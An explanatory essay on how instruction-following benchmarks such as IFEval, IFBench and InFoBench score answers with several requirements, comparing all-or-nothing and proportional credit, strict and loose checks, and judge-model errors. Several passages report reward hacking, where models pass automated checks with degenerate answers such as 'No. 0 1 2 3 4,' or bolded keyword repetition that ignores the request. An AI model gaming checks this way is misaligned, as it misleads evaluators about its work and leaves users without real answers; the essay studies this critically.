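# Partial credit in instruction-following scores and the idea of graded success behind it

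## What a score counts when a request has several requirements

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Much of its practical use depends on instruction following, which means doing what a request asks in the form it specifies. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests (prompts) with a procedure for marking the answers. Marking is easy when a prompt asks for one thing, but most requests ask for several, and models often deliver some and miss others. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide how much credit to give such an answer.

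Benchmarks score such requests differently. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which reports, among other figures, the share of prompts for which the answer meets every requirement. InFoBench (2024) reports the share of individual requirements that answers meet. FollowBench (2024) tracks both figures as it adds requirements one at a time.

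Suppose a shop's software asks a model to return a customer's order as valid JSON, include the order number, use at most 50 words, and leave out the phone number. JSON is a plain-text format for data with labelled fields, and other programs can read it only if every bracket and quotation mark is in place. The specification is everything the request asks of the answer. Each part judged separately is a requirement, which benchmark papers also call a "constraint" or "instruction". A verdict is the judgement, usually yes or no, on whether an answer meets one requirement. The example is close to real test material such as IFEval, whose 25 types of requirement include JSON output, required keywords, word limits and forbidden words.

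Suppose there are three answers. Answer A gives the order in short JSON, with the order number and without the phone number. Answer B is the same but includes the phone number. Answer C reads "Thank you, your order is on its way."

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | yes | yes | no |
| Order number included | yes | yes | no |
| At most 50 words | yes | yes | yes |
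| Phone number left out | yes | no | yes |
| All-or-nothing credit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional credit | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

A scoring rule is a function that turns the verdicts on an answer into a score. The last two rows apply two such rules. Each verdict $v_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $n$ is the number of requirements. All-or-nothing credit is the product $v_1 v_2 \cdots v_n$, which is 1 if the answer meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Proportional credit is the share of requirements met, $(v_1 + v_2 + \cdots + v_n)/n$.

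All-or-nothing credit gives B, a complete order with one unwanted field, the same score as C, which contains no order at all. Proportional credit gives them different scores, but C still earns half marks. A blank page would also earn half marks, because it has fewer than 50 words and no phone number.

### Checking, combining and averaging

A benchmark's final percentage depends on three separate decisions, and papers often run them together.

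Scores depend partly on how strictly each requirement is checked. Suppose a model writes "Here is the order:" and then flawless JSON. A program that reads JSON will reject the text because of its opening line, so the answer fails the strict check of Zhou and colleagues. Their loose check also tests edited copies of the answer, with the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold type removed, and accepts the answer if any version passes. They note that an answer that breaks a word limit may therefore pass once its first line is removed. The loose check can also accept different versions for different requirements. If the request also requires an order number, and it appears only in the opening line, the original answer passes on the order number and the trimmed copy passes on JSON. The answer can then pass every requirement even though no single version meets them all.

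A check can also score how close a response comes to meeting a requirement. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used 36 checking programs that each return a pass or fail and a number between 0 and 1. If a prompt asks for 50 words, a 48-word answer fails but scores about 0.96. This partial credit within one requirement differs from proportional credit across requirements, which can be 0.75 even when every check returns only pass or fail.

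After each requirement has been checked, a scoring rule combines the verdicts within each answer, and the choice of rule affects the overall test score. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) gives two IFEval scores for the model Qwen3-14B, answering directly without a written-out reasoning stage. The model met every requirement on 76.52 percent of prompts, which is its joint satisfaction rate, and met 82.73 percent of all the individual requirements, which is its average satisfaction rate. Both figures come from the same answers and the same checks.

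That leaves the question of how to average over prompts of different lengths. A pooled average throws all the requirements in the test into one heap and takes the share met, so prompts with more requirements weigh more. A per-prompt average first works out each prompt's own share and then takes the mean of those, so every prompt weighs the same. Imagine a test with two prompts, the order request with its four requirements and another prompt whose only requirement is to answer in French:

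| | Order request | French request | Pooled average | Per-prompt average | Joint satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 | 1/2 |
| Model Y | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 |

Y is ahead on the pooled average, X is ahead on the per-prompt average, and they tie on the joint satisfaction rate, although all three scores use the same verdicts. The two averages can differ only when some prompts have more requirements than others.

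IFEval's instruction-level accuracy is pooled across prompts, while the constraint-level accuracy in *EIFBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of very long multi-task prompts, is a per-prompt average. When Senthil Kumar compares groups of requirements, he first averages within each type of requirement so that a common type doesn't outweigh a rare one.

These decisions are hard to tell apart by name because papers use the same terms differently. Zhou and colleagues use "strict" to describe how a single requirement is checked, while Vasileva uses it for the rate at which all requirements are met together. In *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, "strict accuracy" combines both meanings, since the answer must meet every requirement exactly as the model wrote it. "Instruction-level" in IFEval refers to single requirements. In *EIFBENCH*, an instruction is a task with several constraints,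 and its score is the product of their verdicts, so one failure makes the score for the whole instruction zero. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) presents its prompt-level accuracy as an estimate of how many perfectly compliant answers to expect, but computes it as the percentage of constraints that each answer respects, which is proportional credit.

Some scores deliberately combine these options. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the test in an open library of evaluation code, distinguishes the level of scoring from the strictness of checking, but defines its final accuracy as the mean of all four combinations. If strict and loose checks agree, model X gets 0.55 on this measure and model Y gets 0.65. Someone who sees only the 0.65 can't work out the separate scores that Y received.

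### Where the verdicts come from

Either a program or another language model supplies the verdicts. A program can count words, search for a phone number or test whether a text is valid JSON, and it returns the same result every time. But it can only check what appears in the text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually, where the answer doesn't show whether the model obeyed. Requirements such as "be polite" need a reader. To save money, that reader is now usually a judging model, which receives the request, the answer and the list of requirements and returns a verdict on each requirement.

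Judging models make mistakes, and they tend to give too much credit. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 requirements as met, partly met or not met, then asked seven models to do the same. Across eleven combinations of model and settings, the judges matched the human label on 77 to 86 percent of requirements. Only three of the eleven did better than a judge that always answered "met", which would have matched on 85 percent because 555 of the 653 labels were "met". The judges were weakest on partly met requirements, which they marked as met more often than as partly met. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found substantial noise when advanced models checked fine-grained criteria for research and coding tasks.

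The effect of a wrong verdict depends on the scoring rule. If a judge overlooks the phone number in answer B, proportional credit rises from 0.75 to 1 and all-or-nothing credit from 0 to 1. If a judge wrongly accepts C as valid JSON, proportional credit rises by 0.25, but all-or-nothing credit stays at 0 because the order number is still missing. All-or-nothing credit is therefore most sensitive to judging errors on answers that nearly meet every requirement.

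### From following to understanding

People who build these tests tend to describe them in terms of understanding as well as obedience. Zhou and colleagues motivate IFEval by the need for models to "accurately interpret and follow" instructions. *Can Large Language Models Understand Real-World Complex Instructions?* (2023) uses the word "understand" in its title, and its benchmark evaluates how well models follow complex real-world instructions. Vasileva, the most explicit, takes the gap between her graded scores and her pass rates to show that a model has understood a requirement without fully satisfying it.

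There is a respectable reason for reading scores this way. *Meaning, Understanding and Action* (2022), a chapter in the tradition of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, asks when a child counts as understanding an imperative such as "Pass the butter". It suggests that she understands once she reacts in the right way often enough, and that the right reaction to an imperative is presumably to do as it asks. On that view, we judge understanding by compliance, in children and presumably in anyone else. But the criterion applies to a record over many occasions. It doesn't settle what to conclude from one answer, and it doesn't cover a hearer who carries out three parts of a four-part imperative.

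Another tradition in the philosophy of language separates understanding a request entirely from complying with it. It starts from Paul Grice's account of what it is for a speaker to mean something, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sets out. The speaker intends to produce some effect in an audience, intends the audience to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be the audience's reason for responding. For a request, the effect is an action. Strawson's *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964) added that a hearer understands an utterance correctly only if they recognise the speaker's actual intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006), most philosophers have since followed John Searle in holding that this understanding is enough for communication to succeed, even if the hearer doesn't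 believe what the speaker says or do what the speaker asks.

Communicative success means that a hearer has understood what a speaker meant. On this account, that happens once the hearer recognises what the speaker intended to convey. A clerk who knows that the phone number must stay out, but carelessly leaves it in, has still understood the request. What this recognition requires is disputed. Pagin (2008), in *What is Communicative Success?*, remarks that we are usually, and rightly, confident of having understood one another, without any clear idea of what the success consists in.

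If that is right, someone can follow a request without understanding it, or understand it without following it. Valente, in *On Successful Communication, Intentions and False Beliefs*, discusses a case from the philosopher Brian Loar in which Smith says "That man is a stockbroker" about someone on television. Jones thinks Smith means a man they both see on the train. Neither knows that it is the same man. Jones ends up with a true belief about the right person but has still misunderstood Smith, and he would pass any test that checked only whom he has in mind.

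Senthil Kumar, who describes IFEval's requirements as "often easy to understand but unforgiving", examined the reasoning that Qwen3 models write before they answer. When a requirement involved counting or coordinating parts of an answer, the reasoning often contained material relevant to the rule, but its degree of relevance barely predicted whether the final answer complied. Average relevance was highest where the model failed with written reasoning and passed without it. Kumar's measure of relevance, borrowed from web search, is rough, and a model can mention a rule without understanding it. Still, a "no" verdict is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the request.

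A perfect score can be at least as misleading. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied IFBench, a successor to IFEval whose programs check only the requirements added to a request, not the request itself. Given one request without the added requirement, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation that three judging models scored 9.33 out of 10 on average. When it was also required to include exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges' average fell to 2.00, but the benchmark gave the answer full credit. Across the frontier models they compared, higher scores on the added requirements tended to go with lower answer quality. The shop's request has the same problem. A JSON text containing only the order number meets all four requirements but leaves out the customer's order. No scoring rule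 can fix this, because all four verdicts are already yes.

Vasileva's graded scores have the same problem. If a prompt asks for 50 words and the answer has 48, the model may have registered the number and miscounted, or it may have registered only that the answer should be short. The score is 0.96 in both cases because it depends only on the answer.

A score might be meant to measure either how far the answer succeeds as an answer or how far the model understood the request. Proportional credit treats either one as a sum of separate contributions, one from each requirement. Giving answer B 0.75 assumes that the phone number lowers the total by exactly a quarter, that broken JSON would have lowered it by the same amount, and that neither deduction depends on the rest of the answer. For the shop this is doubtful, since a program that cannot read the JSON cannot use the order number inside it.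 For understanding, it is hard even to say what the claim would be. The model behind answer B may have understood the whole request and slipped, or it may have missed one clause, in which case it is not obvious that it understood three quarters of what the speaker meant. This leaves open what must be true of either kind of success for a sum of verdicts to measure it.

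## Credit only when every requirement is met

All-or-nothing credit doesn't add up verdicts, so there is no need to ask what their sum measures. IFEval is the best-known test that reports scores this way.

### How IFEval works

Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid human markers, who are slow and expensive, and model judges, whose mistakes would affect the scores. So they used only requirements that a short program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words", and excluded ones like "write with a funny tone". Their 25 types of requirement fall into nine groups: keywords, language, length, letter case, punctuation, format, added content such as a postscript, the way a response starts or ends, and combinations such as repeating the request before answering it.

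Simply attaching random requirements to a base prompt such as "write an essay" would produce contradictions, for example five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. It would also repeat the same phrasing throughout, so a model might do well just by handling that phrasing. Zhou and colleagues built their prompts in four steps instead:

1. They appended one to three randomly chosen requirements to each base prompt.
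2. They showed a language model a few examples and had it pick out illogical prompts, which they removed.
3. They had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, again from a few examples.
4. They checked and edited the results by hand, one by one.

This produced 541 prompts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), which uses IFEval to compare training methods, counts 834 requirements in them. No prompt has more than three requirements, and at least 248 prompts must have exactly one. All-or-nothing credit and proportional credit give the same score on those single-requirement prompts.

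An example prompt in Inspect Evals asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with three requirements. The summary must have at least 300 words, no commas, and at least three highlighted section titles. Each requirement has a verification function that takes the response and returns true or false. A 320-word summary with three highlighted titles and one comma gets two trues and one false.

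Write $v_{p,i}$ for the verdict on requirement $i$ of prompt $p$, $n_p$ for the number of requirements in that prompt, and $P$ for the number of prompts. IFEval's two levels of accuracy are then

$$\text{prompt-level} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\prod_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{p,i} \qquad\qquad \text{instruction-level} = \frac{\sum_p\sum_i v_{p,i}}{\sum_p n_p}$$

The summary with the comma adds two to the numerator on the right and nothing to the sum on the left.

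### Strict and loose checks

Programs can be too literal. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type stop the text from matching. Zhou and colleagues added the loose check for such cases. Applying none, one, two or all three of its edits (to the asterisks, the first line and the last line) gives eight versions of the response, and the loose verdict is the best of the eight:

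$$v_i^{\text{loose}} = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} v_i(T_t(r))$$

where $r$ is the response and $T_t$ is one of the eight transformations. One of the eight leaves the response as it is, so a loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

The loose check produces false positives. Besides the word limits already mentioned, some requirements forbid the text that the edits remove. One of the 25 types requires the model to repeat the request and say nothing before it. A response that opens with "Sure, here it is:" breaks that rule, but the loose check deletes the line and accepts the response. Prompt-level loose accuracy takes the maximum over versions of the answer for each requirement, then multiplies the results, so different requirements can pass on different versions. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

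Their 2023 results for two models, in percent, were:

| | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, strict | 76.89 | 43.07 |
| Requirements, strict | 83.57 | 55.76 |
| Prompts, loose | 79.30 | 46.95 |
| Requirements, loose | 85.37 | 59.11 |

PaLM 2 S was the small version of Google's model, and Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with GPT-4. The loose check passed 13 answers from GPT-4 and 21 from PaLM 2 S that the strict check had failed.

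### Where the scores stand now

Scores have risen since these figures were published. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the prompt-level strict accuracy of 46 models. GPT-5 reached 95.9 percent and the open model Llama-3.3-70B 92.1 percent, while the very small Qwen3-0.6B reached 58.0 percent. The researchers had corrected some faulty prompts first, so the comparison with 2023 is not exact, but the best models clearly have little room left to improve on this test.

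They also applied the all-or-nothing rule to groups of prompts. Each of the 541 prompts got nine close variants, which reworded it, changed a detail or added a harmless extra requirement, and a model earned credit only if it passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell to 78.4 percent and Llama-3.3-70B's to 71.0.

Developers still print IFEval scores on model cards, the descriptions they publish with a model, but it is often hard to tell which score they mean. LLM Reference, a website that collects such figures, took 88.9 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 from Alibaba's card in November 2026. The row on the card is labelled only "IFEval". The next entry in the website's ranking, at 86.9, is a loose score. If the first score is strict, the real gap is wider than it looks. *Jais 3* (2026), a developer's report on an Arabic-centred model, avoids the problem by reporting prompt-level and instruction-level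 scores under both the strict and loose checks. Averaging these four scores into one number makes the result ambiguous in a different way, and affects how models rank.

### IFBench

High scores on IFEval might mean that models follow instructions well, or only that they have learned its 25 types of instruction. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts, to find out which (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). They wrote 58 new types of requirement, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. For most of the test, they added these requirements to unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and people checked that each requirement suited its prompt.

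GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time, scored below 50 percent on IFBench. Its new requirements are harder in themselves, and models had practiced them less. Longer lists of requirements can't explain the drop from IFEval, since IFBench prompts have at most two and IFEval prompts have up to three. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's types, but their training results only partly support this. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval's types and 29 others, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The training carried over to IFBench's unfamiliar types, but the model still scored far lower on them than on the familiar ones.

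According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page, a model passes a prompt if and only if it satisfies all the constraints. Papers differ in whether they use the strict or loose version of this score. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) reports the strict score, while Yoon and colleagues use the loose one. Small differences in either score mean little. *ComplexIF* (2026) puts the 95 percent confidence interval for a score near 45 percent at about 5.6 points in each direction, because 300 prompts give only 300 passes or failures. IFBench nonetheless has some influence. Ai2, the institute behind it, reports that the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis has added it to the index it uses to rank models.

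### One request, one condition of satisfaction

Pyatkin and colleagues say that a useful output should correspond to the whole of a user's specification and not just the general topic. The case for all-or-nothing credit turns that thought into an argument with three premises:

1. A request has one condition of satisfaction.
2. That condition is the conjunction of the request's parts: this part and that part and every other.
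3. An answer that misses a part is not what the speaker asked for.

The first premise has respected philosophical origins. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle held that statements, orders and promises each have conditions of satisfaction. A statement is satisfied if it is true, an order if the hearer obeys it, and a promise if the speaker keeps it. A statement's words have to fit the world, while an order requires the hearer to make the world fit the words. A statement made of four clauses joined by "and" is false if any clause is false. If requests work the same way, a request with four parts is unsatisfied if any part is missing. The product $v_1 v_2 \cdots v_n$ is the truth value of that conjunction, written as 1 or 0.

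This makes the joint satisfaction rate easy to interpret as the share of requests that the model satisfied. No one has to decide how much a word limit should count relative to a JSON format. The rate also doesn't depend on how finely the benchmark divides a request, as long as the parts together cover the same requirements.

However, the argument shows only that the request went unsatisfied, not that the answer is worthless. Someone who promised to repay £100 and repaid £95 has broken the promise, but the lender still has £95. Concluding that an incomplete answer is worthless requires a further premise about what the speaker can do with it, and that varies from case to case.

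The first premise also fails for some messages. "Translate this letter, and what time is it in Lima?" contains two requests, and a correct translation fully satisfies one of them even if the model doesn't give the time. To count the requests in a message, it helps to ask whether the speaker would have wanted each part without the others. Grammar is a less reliable guide, since "and" can join two errands or two features of one object. Most IFEval prompts are single requests by this test. For example, a user would want three highlighted titles only as part of the summary.

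Searle's account is also stricter than any benchmark, because a hearer obeys an order only by doing the thing because of the order. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model must say in fewer than 487 words who built the first artificial ice rink. It replies with a name, a place and a year, and the reply would have been short even without the limit. The program correctly records that the text has fewer than 487 words, but this is almost no evidence of whether the model was obeying.

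### Near misses and longer lists

Critics of all-or-nothing credit usually complain that it treats a near miss like a total failure. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 failed 125 prompts and missed 137 requirements under strict scoring. Each failed prompt had at least one miss, so at most 12 prompts had more than one, and at least 113 had exactly one. For PaLM 2 S, the same reasoning gives at least 247 of 308. Many of those prompts had only one requirement, so not all of these were near misses, but failing several requirements at once was unusual.

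Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar pattern with up to five requirements per prompt. Llama-3.1-405B met every requirement on 21 percent of prompts and missed at most one on 44 percent. For three other models, the share also more than doubled when one miss was allowed. For a fifth, Qwen-72B, it rose from 26 to 100 percent, an outlier that Pyatkin and colleagues mention but don't explain.

A defender of all-or-nothing scoring can accept all this. Two answers that both fail can differ in quality, and their shared score means only that neither satisfied the request. That is the right thing to measure for the shop's order, because software that can't read the JSON can't use a nearly correct file. But the score is a poor guide for someone who will edit the answer anyway and can delete a comma in a second.

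All-or-nothing credit is also a poor guide for training. Pyatkin and colleagues count only complete successes in their benchmark, but when they train models by rewarding answers that pass the checks, the reward is a weighted sum over the requirements. This is probably because a model that never meets five requirements at once would otherwise get the same reward for meeting four as for meeting none.

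For a given number of missed requirements, the joint satisfaction rate is highest when the misses fall on the same answers. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, one version of Qwen2.5-7B met every requirement on 12 more of the 541 prompts than another version did (2.22 points), but met only 8 more requirements in total (0.96 points). Its misses were concentrated on fewer prompts, though a difference of 12 prompts could easily be chance. Favoring concentrated misses makes sense if any miss ruins an answer. If someone has to repair the answers, the total number of misses may matter more.

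Longer lists of requirements also tend to score lower under all-or-nothing credit, because adding a requirement can change a given answer's credit from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1. In Pyatkin and colleagues' data, 54 percent of the fully correct answers were to prompts with one requirement and only 2 percent to prompts with five, though this also depends on how many prompts of each length there were. Within a single test, the lower scores seem right, since longer requests are harder to satisfy and a score that hid this would mislead the user. Between tests, however, a difference such as 60 percent against 40 percent may reflect the length of the lists more than the quality of the models. FollowBench adds requirements one at a time and shows how quickly the share of answers that meet all of them falls.

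### Requirements that nobody listed

According to the second premise, a response satisfies a prompt only if it satisfies *all* its parts. IFEval multiplies the results for only the parts it can check. The ice-rink prompt asks for a name, a location and a year, but IFEval checks only the word limit, so the one-word answer "Napoleon" would pass. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, a prompt for a story from a man's perspective. The program checks only how often the letter "i" appears, so a response consisting of any single letter passes. Another prompt asks for a summary of the life of Raymond III, but three hundred words about football would pass if they had three highlighted titles and no commas.

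Dong and colleagues accept that the score doesn't assess the task itself, but argue that meeting the constraints is necessary for following the whole prompt. This is true, so apart from checking errors, the prompt-level score is an upper limit on the share of requests the model really satisfied. The true share can be much lower, and training can widen the gap. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, one of their trained models was asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The answer had to use certain keywords, highlight at least six sections and contain at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and didn't mention the price.

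Yoon and colleagues measured the effect across five model configurations. Training that rewarded only the listed requirements raised the average IFBench score from 26.98 to 44.93, but a judging model's rating of how well the answers served the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The rating fell by an average of 2.05 points among answers that failed before training and passed afterwards, which count as new successes on the benchmark.

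All-or-nothing credit can use a longer list of requirements. A benchmark could add "the text summarises the life of Raymond III" as one more factor in the product, and a text about football would then score zero. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) includes content requirements in its benchmark of document-writing tasks, although it combines the verdicts in a weighted sum. But a program can't check such a requirement, so a judging model has to, and its mistakes then affect the product.

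### How checking errors compound

Suppose a checker wrongly fails each met requirement 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. An answer that meets all $n$ requirements then gets credit with probability $0.98^n$.

| Requirements per prompt | Perfect answers failed under all-or-nothing credit | Average loss under proportional credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
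| 40 | 55% | 2% |

Errors are rarely independent in practice, since one odd opening line can cause errors in several checks at once. With ten requirements and a 2 percent error rate on each, the loss could be anywhere from 2 percent, if the errors always coincide, to 20 percent, if they never do.

The chance of wrongly giving full credit, by contrast, falls with each requirement an answer misses. If a checker overlooks a miss 10 percent of the time, an answer with one miss has at most a 10 percent chance of full credit. With three misses, each overlooked independently, the chance is at most 0.1 percent. All-or-nothing credit therefore handles bad answers well even when the checker is lenient, but a harsh checker makes it unreliable for good answers.

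Checking programs seem to err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checking in training, cites a rule-based program that rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers on the mathematics test MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. This rate probably doesn't apply to IFEval, because mathematical answers can take many equivalent forms and are harder to check than the number of commas in a response.

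IFEval does have faults of its own. Dong and colleagues found a small number of flawed prompts of four kinds:

- One prompt asked for the character "#" at least four times, but the checking program accepted only letters.
- In another, the prompt asked for at least six uses of the letter "o" and the program checked for fewer than six.
- A third asked for exactly six asterisks and showed seven.
- A fourth told the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to avoid commas.

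Unlike the rest, the last kind of request is impossible to satisfy, so zero is the correct score for every model, even if we learn nothing about the models from it.

Compounding is a minor problem on IFEval. GPT-5 failed only 4.1 percent of the corrected prompts, so the strict check wrongly failed at most that share of its answers. The lists of requirements are short, the loose check passes some answers that the strict check wrongly fails, and researchers can fix faulty prompts once they find them.

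None of this helps much with long lists and judging models. The ComplexConstraints benchmark has 10 to 40 criteria per prompt, according to Goldstein and colleagues. By the table above, a 2 percent error rate would wrongly fail 18 percent of perfect answers on the shortest of these lists and 55 percent on the longest. Judging models probably err more often than that. The one Goldstein and colleagues used scored 0.73 against human labels on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and oversights and is 1 for a perfect judge. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judges generally do better on numerical and format constraints, which have fairly explicit standards and which a program could often check anyway. A content requirement would stop an essay on football from passing as a life of Raymond III, but it would also make a good summary more likely to fail by mistake.

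## Credit for each requirement met

Under proportional credit, a single wrong verdict on a long list of requirements changes the score much less. InFoBench is the best-known test that scores this way. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, designed it to address a different problem, which is that raters find it hard to agree when an answer follows only part of an instruction. They replaced the overall rating with a list of narrow yes/no questions and used the share of yeses as the score.

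### How InFoBench works

InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. The easy set contains 252 instructions from an earlier collection, with an average of 2.74 questions each. Qin and colleagues wrote the hard set, which has 248 instructions from 72 fields and an average of 6.29 questions each. One expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second checked them. They continued until both found the instruction natural and every question clear and atomic, covering a single requirement.

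One hard instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews by ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must follow. The experts split the instruction into eight questions, such as whether each review is one sentence long and whether the summary captures the key points.

The score is called the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR. If $r_{i,j}$ is the verdict on requirement $j$ of instruction $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of requirements in that instruction, then

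$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_k m_k}\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of instruction $i$'s requirements that the answer meets. The first form is the same calculation as IFEval's instruction-level accuracy. The second shows that DRFR is a pooled average, because each prompt's share counts in proportion to its number of requirements. The hotel prompt, with eight, weighs four times as much as a prompt with two. It makes up 0.36 percent of the total score and the shorter prompt 0.09 percent, while a per-prompt average would give each of them 0.2 percent. The hard set has just under half of the instructions but 69 percent of the weight.

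Qin and colleagues used GPT-4 to answer the questions about six models' responses. All six models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date. The last column below is the unweighted mean of the scores on the two sets.

| | Easy set | Hard set | DRFR overall | Mean of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 90.1 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.4 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
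| Claude 2.1 | 82.9 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 87.3 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.6 | 82.1 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.1 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 80.6 |

Claude 2.1 was the only model that did better on the hard set than on the easy one. It came third on the pooled score and fifth when the two sets counted equally. When Qin and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge, every model's overall score fell by between 3.9 and 6.0 points, more than the 2.3 points separating second place from fifth.

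### The agreement study

The main evidence for DRFR is a comparison with ordinary ratings. Three experts in language processing judged five models' answers to 50 instructions, half from each set. They first rated the answers from 1 to 5 and then answered the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues calculated the share of yes verdicts each expert gave each answer. For each instruction, they then compared the models two at a time and noted which one the expert scored higher or whether they tied. Five models make ten pairs, so the 50 instructions gave 500 comparisons for each method.

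They measured agreement among the experts with Fleiss' kappa, $\kappa = (P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is how often pairs of experts agreed and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

| | Easy set | Hard set | All 50 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Share of requirements met | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.532 |

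The experts agreed considerably more about which answer was better when they worked through the questions. The gain in Qin and colleagues' figures is larger on the easy set, although they say the effect was particularly strong on the hard set. The order of the tasks may also explain some of the gain. The experts rated the answers first, which kept the questions from influencing the ratings but meant that they were already familiar with those answers when they came to the questions.

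Even among the narrow questions, there were roughly 30 to 40 percent where one expert disagreed with the other two on at least two of the five models' answers. Some questions contained wording that people can reasonably read differently, such as "appealing" or "around 250 words".

The study doesn't show that the share of requirements met is the right measure of success. Qin and colleagues compared it only with overall ratings. They didn't report how well the experts agreed on all-or-nothing credit, which they could have calculated from the same verdicts. If three experts agree on every verdict, they also agree on the share, the product and any other score computed from those verdicts. Agreement on the questions is therefore a reason to ask narrow questions, but it is little help in deciding how to combine the results.

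Narrow questions do not always produce more agreement. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had physicians judge answers to patients' questions, either as a whole or sentence by sentence. Judging each sentence raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to 0.90 but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32. The researchers suggest that a rater can check a fact within one sentence, whereas relevance depends on how several sentences work together.

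Medical educators have compared checklists with overall ratings for much longer. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound and found the checklist more reliable than the overall rating, though both distinguished levels of expertise. But it cites earlier studies in which experts' overall ratings tracked growing clinical competence better than checklists did. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found that its checklist had poor reliability and a correlation of only 0.19 with a rating of overall performance. So checklists aren't always reliable, and even a reliable one may not be the best measure of skill.

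Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, used InFoBench's 250 expert-rated answers to test whether checklists written by GPT-4o would bring eight judging models closer to the experts' 1-to-5 ratings. Using the checklists only where a judge's ratings were inconsistent made no statistically significant difference for any of the eight. Yet more than half of the checklist items they compared appeared in both the generated and human-written lists. The experts' overall ratings may have reflected something that the questions leave out, or they may simply have been noisy, as the low kappa suggests.

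### Grading within a requirement

DRFR gives partial credit for an instruction but not for a requirement. Qin and colleagues count even a minor deviation as a no, so an answer fails the question about length if just one of its ten reviews has two sentences. If it meets every other requirement, it scores 7/8, the same as if all ten reviews were too long.

One of their case studies shows the same problem. The models had to describe the plot of Star Wars in a sentence where each word begins with the last letter of the previous word and the initials cover the whole alphabet. GPT-4 kept the chain going for most of its words, though the plot became hard to follow. Gemini Pro wrote an ordinary sentence about Jedi Knights fighting Sith Lords. The experts judged that each answer met two of the four requirements, being a sentence and describing the plot.

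Some later tests also record when an answer partly meets a requirement. For MCJudgeBench, Lee and colleagues took requests from InFoBench and the more complex ComplexBench, and had annotators mark a requirement "partial" when there was clear evidence that an answer met part of it. Of the 98 requirements that answers didn't fully meet, 33 were marked "partial". Lee and colleagues don't give the label a numerical value, but counting it as half a point would raise the average satisfaction rate from 85.0 to 87.5 percent.

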